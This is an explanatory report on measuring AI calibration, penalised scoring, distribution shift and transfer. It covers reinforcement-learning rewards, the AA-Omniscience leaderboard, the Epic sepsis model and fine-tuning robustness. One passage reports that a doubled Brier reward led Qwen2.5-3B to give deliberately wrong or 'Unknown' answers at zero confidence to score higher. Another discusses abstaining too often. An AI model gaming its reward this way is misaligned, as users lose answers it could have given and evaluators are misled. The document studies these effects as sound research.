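| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 / 22.6 | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3 / 12.3 | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 |
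| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4 / 19.3 | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 |
| XSTest | 79.8 / 18.9 | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 |

Reinforcement learning gave about three points more accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, but about twice the calibration error. The pattern held at nearly every model size. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 24.4 after reinforcement learning and 7.4 after supervised fine-tuning for the smallest model, 17.0 and 8.8 for the middle one, and 14.8 and 6.0 for the largest.

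The models were already overconfident before this training, and reinforcement learning lowered their average ECE from 18.2 to 13.3. ECE fell because the models made fewer errors, while their confidence stayed near 100%. When confidence is always 100%, ECE equals the error rate, which here fell from 19.9% to 14.0%.

To find out why confidence stayed so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models. In at least 94% of the responses, the answer token had a probability above 99%. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer at least 92% of the time and was again almost certain. This is the weakness of token probabilities described in the previous section. Reinforcement learning could not correct it because it strengthens responses that a model already produces,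 and almost none of those were moderately confident. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is therefore somewhat unfair, since only reinforcement learning puts written reasoning before the token whose probability is used to measure confidence.

Stated confidence avoids this problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward only for correct answers, then asked it to state its confidence. After training on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, its accuracy on six other datasets barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training on mathematics, its accuracy on five other datasets rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.45 to 0.49. Confidence must have grown more than accuracy did. This is better evidence that rewarding accuracy makes a model more overconfident,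 though the effect is modest and the model was badly overconfident before this training.

### Rewards that score confidence too

Damani and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that includes its stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance p of being right. That reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

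| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy on that subject | ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The new reward lowered accuracy by less than a point on the subject the model was trained on. On other datasets, accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other, and calibration improved greatly but remained poor, with an average gap of more than 20 points between confidence and accuracy. In a variant, the researchers gave the model 500 written examples of how to analyse its own uncertainty before the mathematics training. This lowered ECE on other datasets to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below that of the untrained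 model. They suspect the model lost earlier skills while learning from the examples.

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On HotpotQA, this gave an ECE of 0.07 with no change in accuracy, but it required running two large models.

Giving the calibration term too much weight can encourage wrong answers. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between zero and one half. On hard questions, the model can then score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores exactly 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this with Qwen2.5-3B in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. On a version of HotpotQA with some source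 paragraphs removed, the model trained with a reward for correctness only was right on 62.7% of easy questions and 21.0% of hard ones. With the doubled Brier term, those figures fell to 53.0% and 9.6%, and some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. Accuracy fell almost to zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed on BigMath, another mathematics set.

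Tan and colleagues show how calibration rewards relate to the penalty rule. Imagine asking the same question under every threshold t from 0 to 1. A system that states confidence c should answer wherever t is below c and abstain elsewhere. If w(t) is the weight given to each threshold, the total rewards are

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the rewards for right and wrong answers are 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Equal weights give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for an error grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Shifting weight from low thresholds to high ones increases the penalty for overconfidence.

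This lets Tan and colleagues order rewards by how strongly they favour overconfidence. Rewarding correctness alone favours it most, the Brier reward is in the middle and the equal-weight reward favours it least. The team tested eight rewards along this range on three models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, though not every model on every dataset. The trained models' average overconfidence tended to follow the predicted order. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, which they attribute to answers in an invalid format.

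None of these eight rewards creates an incentive to answer wrongly, and Tan and colleagues report accuracy largely similar to that of correctness-only training. On the medium BigMath questions, accuracy was between 74.4% and 75.7% for all eight. But a reward with the right optimum may still be hard to train on. On the easy part of DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B reached 53.1% with the correctness reward, 51.1% with the Brier reward and only 33.1% with the equal-weight reward.

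Yaldiz and colleagues tried a different way to correct token probabilities. They kept ordinary reinforcement learning for the reasoning but trained the answer token separately, towards certainty when the answer was right and towards an even split among the options when it was wrong. Averaged over their three models and four tests, accuracy was 86.3%, against 86.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and ECE fell from 13.3 to 8.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning was still better calibrated, with an ECE of 6.3. The 4-billion-parameter model also lost 2.7 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

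High accuracy and good calibration are therefore compatible, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters, though achieving both usually lowers accuracy by a point or two. Abstaining, however, lowers expected accuracy by definition, because any withheld answer might have been right.

### Which models win when errors cost points?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right answer raises it, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The test also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among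 all questions the model did not get right.

The company revised the test in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders, with different settings of the same model counted separately:

| Rank | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
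| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% | Command A+, 14% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on net score but is not in the top three for accuracy. Judging from the published figures, it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no complete answer to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. By attempting more questions than Gemini, it got 9 percentage points more right but also 17 points more wrong.

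The two rankings sometimes agree. In August 2026, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on both, with a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 65%. The rankings differed at the launch in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025) put xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy but Anthropic first on the index because of its low hallucination rate. Shortly afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on the index with only 13 points, mainly through higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that just four of 40 models scored above zero. Today's leaders score far higher, even though the October revision removed questions that had become too easy.

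### Abstaining too often, and choosing the penalty

A system can also abstain too often. Refusing every question avoids hallucinations entirely, so a low hallucination rate alone is little evidence of usefulness. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, but it is not in the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

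A penalised score also discourages excessive abstention, because a system gives up expected points when it skips a question it has an above-threshold chance of answering correctly. Suppose that system B in the earlier example could have answered 24 of its 30 skipped questions correctly. At a threshold of 75%, attempting all 30 would have gained it 24 points and lost it 18, for a net gain of 6. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, which would show whether a system abstains too much or too little.

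Choosing the penalty is harder, because the harm an error does depends on the use. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. The penalty can also determine which model scores higher. On the figures above, Claude Fable 5.1 would outscore Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty were less than about half a point per error. At a penalty of 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score roughly 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2, assuming neither changed its answers.

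Models might well change their answers if they were given the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose what they call an *open rubric*, in which each question includes the rules for grading errors and abstentions. The same model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, so evaluators need not agree on a single correct penalty.

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a scoring rubric stated in the question. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent. Without the rubric, this method cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rubric, it improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a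 wrong answer. The result at zero is weaker support for the method, because abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, and the models were told to pick the better of their two answers instead.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. Greater knowledge will not eliminate the problem, because some questions are unanswerable for any model, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes.

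Kalai and colleagues expect little from additional hallucination tests as long as the main leaderboards reward guessing. One leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, now gives some credit for avoiding wrong answers. In version 5.0, 10% of the total score comes from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from how often a model avoids a wrong answer on the questions it doesn't get right, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. On the figures above, these weights would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 10.3 of the 15 available points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4.

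## How is performance under changed conditions measured, and does improving it cost accuracy?

A test set from the same source as the training data measures how well a system handles similar data, but systems in use often receive different data. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models to spot tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The models were right on 93.2% of new images from those hospitals and 70.3% of images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The images differed largely because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently.

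### Three kinds of shift

A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and predicts an answer y. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides distribution shift into three kinds:

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, p(x), while the right answer to any given input stays the same. A speech recogniser built from recordings of adults meets covariate shift when children start using it.
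- *Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, p(y), while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, more of the people who visit a clinic have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as in other months.
- *Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and answer, p(y|x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A program that learned from old film reviews would then misread new ones.

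Developers can correct for label shift with arithmetic if they know the new rates. Suppose a model was trained on records in which 10% of patients had flu, and it gives one patient a 20% chance of flu, or odds of 1/4. If 30% of patients now have flu, the odds before considering symptoms have risen from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. The patient's odds rise by the same factor, to about 0.96, which is a 49% chance. Arithmetic cannot correct for concept shift, because some of the old examples now have the wrong labels and developers need new ones.

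All three kinds can arise naturally, unlike a deliberate attack, in which someone searches for inputs that make the system fail.

A model can make more errors when the proportions of different types of input change, even if every type appeared in training. Koh and colleagues trained a model to detect abusive online comments. It was right on 92.2% of comments overall, but on only 56.0% in the demographic group where it did worst. On a website where that group's comments were common, the model's error rate would be much higher than the overall 7.8%.

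### Building a shifted test

One way to check a benchmark score is to make a second test set by following the original procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in 10 categories, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000 categories. They drew images from the original sources and gave labellers the original instructions, collecting 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

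Chance cannot explain falls of that size, since with 10,000 images it moves accuracy by about one point. The remaining explanations were that developers had tuned their models to the old test images over a decade of competition, or that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues tested these by comparing models of different ages. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning, so if tuning had caused the falls, they should have lost the most accuracy. But the more accurate, mostly newer models tended to lose less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The researchers also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest images they had collected. They concluded that their new images were slightly harder, although they had tried to match the old ones.

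A fall in accuracy can reflect a harder test rather than a system's trouble with unfamiliar data. Koh and colleagues controlled for this in a task where models find heads of wheat in photographs of fields. The training photographs came from Europe and the test photographs from North America, and the two sets could differ in difficulty because densely planted wheat is harder to count anywhere. The researchers therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included some North American fields, and tested both models on North American photographs. The second model scored 63.3% and the Europe-only model scored 49.6%. The difficulty of the test photographs affected both models, so it cannot explain this gap.

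That comparison needs plenty of labelled data from the new place, which evaluators often lack. In the tumour task, Koh and colleagues compared scores on different images, so some of the 23-point fall may be due to differences in how hard the images were. Their collection of ten datasets is also weak evidence of how often shift does harm, because they chose datasets with large drops. They found several realistic shifts that lowered performance only slightly, including product reviews from new categories and driving scenes from new places.

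Altering existing test items takes less work than collecting new ones, because an evaluator can add fog or noise to a photograph, or reword a question, and keep the old answer key. However, doing well on altered items may not carry over to natural changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones.

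### Language models with unknown training data

Researchers testing a tumour classifier know which hospitals supplied the training images. But the makers of language models seldom publish all their training text, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a question is out-of-distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust only because the benchmark resembles its training data, and then fail when the user's goal or the form of the interaction changes.

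The test questions may also be in the training data, as probably happened with the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. This *test contamination* raises the score on the original test, so a model can score lower on new questions even if they are no less familiar to it than the average question a user might ask. The two main defences are to write questions after the model's training data ends, which rules out exact copies, and to reword old questions and change their names and numbers, which makes a memorised answer less useful.

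Fresh questions may be harder than the originals, which is the problem Recht and colleagues ran into. One way to check is to test a model whose training ended before the original benchmark appeared. If this older model loses 3 points on the fresh questions and a newer one loses 12, the questions are probably a little harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the newer model's loss. Rewording has a different weakness, because a model that was trained on the original solution may still recognise the method.

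Researchers can also train a model further on known material and define the shift relative to that material. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), researchers trained LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on constructed tasks until both got every in-distribution item exactly right. On new combinations of those tasks, LLaMA's accuracy fell to 8.52% and Qwen's to 0.01%. Both scored zero on tasks further from the training set. The researchers had seen the same pattern in models they trained from scratch, which could not have benefited from unknown earlier training data.

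These results show that a model can be perfectly accurate on practised tasks yet almost unable to recombine them. They are weaker evidence about chatbots in ordinary use, because the additional training was narrow and even nearly correct answers counted as failures unless they matched the expected answer exactly.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) applies the same idea to everyday use. The method measures how far users' later prompts are from those used in a model's *instruction fine-tuning*, the stage of training that teaches it to follow requests, and relates this distance to the model's performance. This requires access to the fine-tuning prompts but not to all the earlier training text. A prompt that is far from the fine-tuning prompts may still be close to something in that earlier text.

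In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), Qwen3-4B was right 91.1% of the time on the classification tasks chosen as the in-distribution set, but only 55.4% on Banking77, where a model must identify what a bank customer wants, and 60.2% on a set of financial tweets. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B fell from 73.3% to 18.4% and 27.6%, while its confidence stayed high. Both new tasks offer many possible answers, so they may be harder. The researchers had not yet trained either model on the in-distribution tasks, so it is especially hard to attribute the fall to unfamiliarity. A different shift, adding inputs that belonged to none of the listed categories, lowered accuracy by only 4 to 5 points, because the models often correctly chose "none of the above".

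### Drop, ratio and effective robustness

Once an evaluator has an original accuracy a and a shifted accuracy s, there are three common ways to compare them:

drop = a − s

ratio = s / a

effective robustness = s − β(a)

Here β(a) is the accuracy on shifted data that other systems with accuracy a on the original data typically reach. Taori and colleagues, who introduced effective robustness, estimated β from 78 standard models trained only on ImageNet's training set.

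Suppose the trend across other systems is β(a) = 1.2a − 34, in percentage points. System A falls from 90% to 72%, and system B from 60% to 47%.

| | Original | Shifted | Drop | Ratio | Expected from trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 72% | 18 | 0.80 | 74% | −2 |
| B | 60% | 47% | 13 | 0.78 | 38% | +9 |

A does better on the ratio, but B does better on the drop and effective robustness. The ratio and effective robustness rank the systems differently because more accurate systems usually keep a larger share of their accuracy. On this trend, a typical system at 90% keeps 82% of its accuracy, so A's 80% is slightly low. A typical system at 60% keeps only 63%, so B's 78% is unusually high.

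Someone who had to use one of these systems under the new conditions should still choose A, which gets 72% right against B's 47%. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher deciding whether to try B's training method on a stronger system. Even then it can be misleading, because a method can raise effective robustness by lowering original accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is a model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. In a test on neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But among the models that the researchers could compare with and without this training, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so the training had on average made them less accurate on the shifted frames.

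The ratio can also overstate how much skill a system retains on multiple-choice tests. With four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy on average, so a system that falls from 50% to 25% has a ratio of 0.5 but may have no skill left.

Effective robustness depends on which systems define the trend and on how the evaluator draws it. A straight line through raw percentages can give absurd predictions. Recht and colleagues fitted one to CIFAR-10:

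new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

For a model with 93.5% original accuracy, the fitted line predicts 85.3%, very close to the measured 85.2%. For a model with 43%, it predicts zero, although guessing among ten categories would give 10%. Taori and colleagues avoid impossible values by converting each accuracy p (as a fraction) to its *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)), before fitting the line, then converting predictions back. Language models raise a bigger problem, because the baseline should consist of models that learned only from the original distribution, and there are few such models to compare with a modern chatbot.

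### Accuracy on the line

The trend that effective robustness relies on is often very regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's original accuracy against its shifted accuracy. They transformed both accuracies with the *probit*, which has much the same effect as the logit. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

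| Original and shifted tests | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, and a later recreation of it (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, and the recreation by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, and later images from the worst-scoring region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, and photographs from other cameras (pretrained models) | 0.881 |
| The same wildlife tests (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 |

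Changing a model's size, training length or amount of original data moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy, but rarely off it. Where this pattern holds, improving ordinary accuracy also improves shifted accuracy, so the two goals don't conflict.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simplified case. Inputs from two classes scatter around opposite centres, with noise of size σ, and a straight boundary separates them. If m is the distance from each centre to the boundary, accuracy is Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probit is the inverse of this function. Now suppose a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to the boundary, so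 that movement hardly matters. The new accuracy is about Φ(αm/γσ), which means that

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with an original accuracy of 97.7% falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The more accurate model loses less, as in the experiment by Recht and colleagues. The argument fails if the model has information about the direction of the shift. Training on broader data may supply that information and lift a model above the line, while an attacker can choose the most damaging direction.

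The trend also has exceptions in real data. On the tumour images, models with 95% original accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, so the original score was almost useless for choosing among them. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44. When the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93, which fits their theory. In the wildlife task, even splitting the original data differently into training and test sets made the trend less regular.

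Even where the line holds, models usually score much lower on the changed test than on the original, and few methods have lifted them above the line. Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts. On newly collected photographs, the best models trained this way had an effective robustness of about one or two points. One of them reached 7.4 points on a test with neighbouring video frames, but some models trained on 100 times more data gained nothing. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to cope with shift. On the abusive comments, the best method raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%, but elsewhere the methods helped little or not at all and sometimes made results considerably worse.

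### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals face the same problem when they buy a finished model. Epic, a health-records company, developed a model that repeatedly estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model can alert staff when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

Epic's own studies of its sepsis model at three sites gave an AUROC with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three outside studies, with 922,754 cases in total, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The model therefore ranked about 35% of pairs in the wrong order in the outside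 studies, compared with 17% to 24% in Epic's.

The results behind this average differed widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier outside validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital therefore could not infer its own result from Epic's studies or from the average of the outside ones.

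These figures don't show how much of the fall came from distribution shift. Sepsis may be harder to predict in some hospitals, whatever data a model learned from. To find out, researchers could train a comparable model on a hospital's own records, as Koh and colleagues did with wheat fields, and see whether it does better there. The scoring method can also change the result. A patient-level evaluation may use the highest score during a patient's stay, while a prediction-level evaluation counts each score separately. A model can therefore do well at the patient level with one high score, even if most of its earlier scores gave no useful warning.

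Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a considerable improvement, but results still varied widely between institutions, and most of the model's many alerts were false. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

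A model can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 15% of other patients. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, about 22% of the flagged patients have it. If only 1% develop it, about 5% of the flagged patients have it. AUROC stays the same when only the rate of sepsis changes (pure label shift), so a hospital also needs to know what share of alerts will be correct at its own rate.

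### When higher original accuracy costs robustness

Two studies found a conflict between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under changed conditions when developers adapted broadly trained image models to a particular task. The usual method, *fine-tuning*, continues training on examples of the task and changes all of the model's internal numbers, or *weights*. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with *linear probing*, which trains only the last layer. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compares it with using the model unadapted. The table shows average accuracies, which are not comparable between the studies because they used different models and tests.

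| Study | Method | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| | Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| | Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |
| Wortsman and colleagues | No adaptation | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| | Fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| | Average of the two models' weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

In both studies, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the original data and lowered it on the shifted data. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is y = x₁ + x₂. A pretrained model already computes the feature x₁ + x₂, and its last layer multiplies it by a number v. In the task's training examples, x₂ is always zero. If developers train only v, it becomes 1, and the model is right on every input.

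If they train everything starting from v = 0, the weight on x₁ changes too. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, because it makes no difference to any training example. With very small training steps, v ends at about 0.79 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model gets every training example right, but for new inputs it computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*. They propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, v would already be 1 when fine-tuning began, so there would be no error to correct.

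The conflict appeared only when the pretrained model was good and the shift was large. When the researchers tested CIFAR-10 models on a close recreation of CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%. Fine-tuning also did better under a larger shift when the pretrained model was of lower quality. When both conditions held, stopping fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when the researchers used the shifted test itself to choose the best stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

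Wortsman and colleagues let fine-tuning finish, then mix its weights θ₁ with the original weights θ₀:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. The averaged model is no larger or slower than either original. Here one network started from the other, and accuracy stays high along the path between them, whereas averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a useless model. As the table shows, the averaged model did better than both originals on each type of test. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the conditions of use, but they caution that they tested only image classification.

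Neither remedy proves that the conflict is always avoidable. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where it isn't. Suppose that in the training photographs, 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand, but in a new region these proportions are reversed. A model that uses only the background will be right 90% of the time under the original conditions and 10% of the time in the new region. A model that uses only the animal might be right 85% of the time in both. Training for accuracy under the original conditions therefore favours the model that uses the background.

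Teney and colleagues looked for such cases in real data by retraining the last layer of ten tumour classifiers with different random starting points and for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly every classifier, longer training slightly raised original accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. Four of five other datasets also showed some inverse relationship between the two. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted only models trained for the same number of passes and put all ten classifiers on one chart. They argue that earlier studies missed it by comparing too narrow a range of models.

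This doesn't overturn the results of Miller and colleagues, who also list the tumour images as an exception. Large differences in quality between models can produce a rising line even if the last stage of training makes each model less robust. The inverse pattern in the tumour data was faint until Teney and colleagues added models they had trained to rely on different features. One of their clearest examples, a set of bird photographs called Waterbirds, has altered backgrounds.

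Their practical advice still matters, because developers normally keep the version of a model with the highest original accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates (the size of the steps in training) gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but shifted accuracies as much as 8 points apart. A developer would need a shifted validation set to notice the larger difference. Koh and colleagues chose their models using such a set, with data from places that appeared in neither the training set nor the final test.

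More recent work on language models tests these findings only indirectly. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to models fine-tuned on worked solutions. As fine-tuning proceeds, a model's first answer is more often right, but its answers to the same question become less varied. To combine the early variety with the later accuracy, the study averages an early and a late version of Gemma-2-2B. It reports better results than the late version when the model could make several attempts at a mathematics problem. This suggests that averaging is useful beyond image models, but variety among answers is not the same as accuracy under shift.

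In *SHIFT-JEV*, fine-tuning raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on shifted tests from 57.5% to 64.2% and left a 4-billion-parameter model's unchanged at about 80%. Neither model showed the loss of accuracy under shift that Kumar and colleagues found. However, the training recipe penalized moving too far from the original model's predictions, which may have protected the models in a similar way to averaging weights. The result suggests that fine-tuning with such a penalty need not reduce small language models' accuracy under shift, but it doesn't show that the same is true of ordinary fine-tuning.

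## How can one tell whether skill at one task carries over to another?

A tumour classifier that keeps its accuracy at a new hospital has coped with unfamiliar images, but its task is the same. To measure transfer, an evaluator needs two tasks: a *source task*, which the system learns first, and a *target task*, which it learns or attempts afterwards. The basic measure is the *transfer gain*:

transfer gain = target score after learning the source task − target score of the same learner without it

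The second term matters because a high target score may only mean that the target is easy. A gain below zero, called *negative transfer*, means the system would have done better on the target without learning the source task.

Suppose a learner scores 60 on the target task from scratch and 75 if it learns the source task first, a gain of 15. Learning the target task then lowers its source score from 90 to 70. This effect of later learning on an earlier task is called *backward transfer*, and here it is −20. Reporting only the gain would leave out this loss, which matters to someone who needs both tasks. The single system averages 72.5 across the two tasks, while two separate learners would score 90 and 60, an average of 75. The developer could also keep a copy of the system from before the target training and use it for the source task, which gives 90 and 75, but this works only if somebody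 can tell which task each input belongs to.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, extend these measures to a sequence of T tasks. After each task, they test the learner on all T. If R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j after learning task i, and b(j) is an untrained network's accuracy on task j, then

backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

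forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], for i from 2 to T

*Forward transfer*, unlike transfer gain, measures the learner before it has seen any examples of the target task. If the learner above scores 30 on the target task immediately after training on the source task, and an untrained network scores 10, forward transfer is 20 and the gain is still 15. A learner could have no forward transfer but a large gain if the source task only made the target task easier to learn.

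Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried several methods on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The table shows final accuracy averaged over all the tasks, then backward transfer in percentage points.

| Method | One pass through each task | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in sequence | 53% / −8 | 43% / −40 |
| A separate small network for each task | 56% / 0 | 67% / 0 |
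| Gradient Episodic Memory | 86% / +5 | 89% / −2 |

The single network forgot more of the earlier tasks when it was trained more on each one. It had enough capacity for all of them, because it reached 89% when trained on the tasks mixed together instead of in order. Separate networks forget nothing, since training on later tasks doesn't change the earlier networks, so a backward transfer of zero doesn't show that a system shares skill between tasks. Gradient Episodic Memory stores some examples of each past task. When a training step would increase the error on those examples, it replaces the step with the nearest one that would not.

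### Three ways to run the test

One test of transfer is linear probing, which trains only a simple classifier on a network's frozen *features*, the numbers it computes just before its final answer. The network cannot learn anything new about the target, so the score depends on what the source task taught it. The test underrates a network whose features would be excellent after a small adjustment.

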